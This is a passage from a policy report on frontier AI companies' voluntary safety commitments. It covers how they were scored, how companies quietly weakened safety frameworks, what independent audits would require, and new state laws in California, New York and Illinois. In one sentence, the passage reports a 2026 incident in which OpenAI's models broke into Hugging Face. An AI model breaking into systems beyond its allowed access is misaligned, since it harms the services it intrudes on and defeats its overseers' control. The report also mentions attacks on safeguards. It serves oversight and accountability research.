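The 92.2% average for watermarking overstates what companies did. Half of them made no audio or image models and received full marks because the commitment did not apply to them. This gave each of them four of the 30 indicators, or 13 percentage points of its total score. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9%, which is still the highest average for any commitment.

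All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Half the companies scored zero for encouraging outsiders to report flaws. A reward scheme works only if people know about it, so a company's silence is much stronger evidence of failure here than it is for security.

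The commitments' wording was a problem throughout. The two researchers who scored each company initially agreed on only 75.6% of the 480 scores, compared with about 85% for the first transparency index. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. It is hard to say whether this was right, because the White House had not defined "protecting children".

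The three exercises disagree most about Meta:

| Company | UK practices, 2023 | Transparency index, 2023 | White House commitments, to end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Near the average | 80.0% |
| Google (Google DeepMind for the UK) | 75% | Near the average | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 75% | Not scored | 73.3% |
| OpenAI | 74% | Well above the average | 83.3% |
| Amazon | 58% | 12, the lowest | 66.7% |
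| Meta | 48% | 54, the highest | 66.7% |

Meta ranked first for transparency because it published a lot about Llama 2, and last on the UK's practices because it had little control over what people did with the model. A customer or regulator who looked at only one of these rankings could be badly misled.

None of the three exercises can show that a commitment changed what a company did. For example, OpenAI was already testing its models before it made any promise to the White House. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report publicly, six months after making commitments, what they had done about each one and what they had changed as a result.

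### Policies that change between readings

Anyone checking whether a company keeps its commitments also has to know which version applies. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks to find changes in what a company had to do. Of 306 such changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

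Zhu then checked whether a reader could have learned about each change from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. The account gave no indication of 30% of the changes. For another 34%, it mentioned the general topic but not what had changed. The accounts did not clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

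Google DeepMind said that a revision of its protocol had "sharpened" its capability levels, but the revision also made a threshold for AI research less exact by removing the figure "2x". OpenAI promised in 2023 to keep enabling outside research and government access. The 2025 version of its protocol left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the 12 items in the changelog mentioned this.

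Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. The coders often disagreed about whether an account identified a change fully or only partly, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the combined 64%. A weaker commitment is not always a worse one, since a company may have good reason to drop a test that doesn't work. Zhu does not claim that companies were hiding anything, and the people who write a changelog may just be keener to describe what they have added.

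Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions. It did not publish one for the largest revision, version 3.0, in which it dropped its original commitment to pause.

### What a third-party audit would have needed

In a third-party audit, an independent body examines a model or a developer's procedures. Such audits could have shown whether companies followed their written commitments, without making them publish their secrets. Nearly everyone in the 2023 expert survey supported these audits, but hardly any of the conditions needed for them existed.

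| Need | What it would have involved | Situation in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The final model, with and without its safeguards; training and test records; interviews with staff | Companies decided what to show |
| Standards | Agreed methods, and agreement on what counts as a failure | Companies set their own thresholds and designed their own tests |
| Independence | Fees that don't depend on the result, and freedom to report a bad one | No common rules |
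| Auditors | People who understand machine learning, security and fields such as biology | A very small field |

Suppose an auditor had wanted to check Anthropic's promise to test a model every time its effective compute rose fourfold, and the training records showed that computing power had tripled between two tests. The company had also introduced a better training method in that time. If the method made each unit of computing power 1.5 times as effective, effective compute rose to 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 times its earlier level, and the second test was late. If it made each unit only 1.3 times as effective, the figure was 3.9 times, and the company kept its promise.

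The auditor would need full access to the records to reach this point, and would then need a standard for measuring the improvement. Without that standard, the auditor would have to accept the company's estimate or argue for another. Yet this is one of the more precise promises in the 2023 policies. Auditing whether a model "substantially" increased the risk of catastrophe would require far more judgment.

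The Alignment Research Center tested what GPT-4 could do, not whether OpenAI had followed a procedure, so its tests were not an audit of this kind. The center also depended on OpenAI for access, and an evaluator may hesitate to criticise a company that can decline to invite it back. An evaluator paid by the company it assesses faces a similar problem. Listed companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors work to published standards and can lose their licences for bad work.

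Researchers could also examine a released model without the company's invitation. Wang and colleagues cite earlier arguments that companies' policies discouraged this by making researchers fear legal action even if they acted in good faith. One remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who follow reasonable rules. It requires little of a company, but it doesn't give researchers access to training records or models still in development.

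An audit also has to use the right version of a policy. If the auditor starts with the current text, the audit accepts every earlier weakening of the policy, and a company could pass each year while promising less and less.

The situation had improved only partly by February 2026. Bengio and colleagues reported that outside assessments of whether developers followed their own frameworks remained limited. Most frameworks were recent, public information was scarce, and there were still no standardised external audits.

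### From voluntary reports to legal duties

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first US attempt to make some of this reporting compulsory. Developers had to give the government their safety test results, but they did not have to publish them or achieve any particular result. The order lasted less than 15 months. The White House commitments remained in place, as Wang and colleagues note, but companies faced no penalty for breaking them.

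The European Union chose legislation, which is harder to undo. Its AI Act entered into force in 2024, followed by a voluntary code of practice in 2025. According to Zhu, companies that sign the code must reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The public may not see these updates.

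In the United States, the states took over regulation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares laws in California, New York and Illinois, all of which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), except those on the Illinois audits, which come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

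| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Annual independent audit | Not required | Not required | From 2028 |

In practice, a developer operating in all three states will have to meet the shortest deadline. New York's law applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue, so bad publicity may deter them more than the fine.

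Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that California's legislators gave up safety and liability provisions to pass the law, after lobbying by the technology industry. The governor had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing this one. The law did not cover the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is a serious gap in a reporting law, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, called it a mistake.

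These laws still leave companies a lot of freedom over what they promise. California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. Zhu points out that a justification explains why a company revised its framework but need not list every change. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of the changes in three revisions made before the law took effect in January 2026, and 67% in five revisions made afterward. These figures show no improvement, but there are too few revisions to conclude that the law had no effect.

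Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little effort, since the people revising a policy already know which sentences they have edited. The list would also give the Illinois auditors a record of what a company had promised at each point in the year.

The audits are the biggest change from the approach of 2023, because someone outside the company will have to examine its conduct regularly. How much they reveal will depend on whether the same four needs are met. The first audits are due in 2028, which leaves little time to agree on standards and train enough auditors.

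### How little is known about effectiveness

Even a perfect audit would show only that a company had followed its policy. Bengio and colleagues (2026) concluded that it was uncertain how well frontier safety frameworks work, and that the legal requirements were too recent to judge in detail. They found a lack of evidence on how well safeguards reduce risk in real use, how far companies meet their voluntary commitments and what stops them. Policymakers had limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their models.

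There is some useful evidence about individual safeguards. For example, attacks designed to get around them have been succeeding less often, although the success rate remains fairly high. But this evidence doesn't show how much a whole protocol, with its thresholds, tests and committees, reduces the chance of a disaster.

The absence of a disaster so far is also weak evidence that the protocols work. Suppose that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% without good protocols and 0.1% with them (both figures are invented). The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 90% in the first case and 99% in the second, so that outcome would be likely either way, even though the protocols cut the yearly risk tenfold.

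Researchers therefore need to study more frequent events, such as near misses, successful attacks on safeguards and the time a company takes to notice a problem. Aviation regulators learn a lot from incidents in which nobody dies. The new state reporting duties could eventually supply similar data for AI, if their definitions cover events like the Hugging Face break-in. A rise in reports would be hard to interpret on its own, because it could mean either that accidents have increased or that companies are reporting them more honestly. Regulators would need to compare the reports with companies' internal records to tell which.
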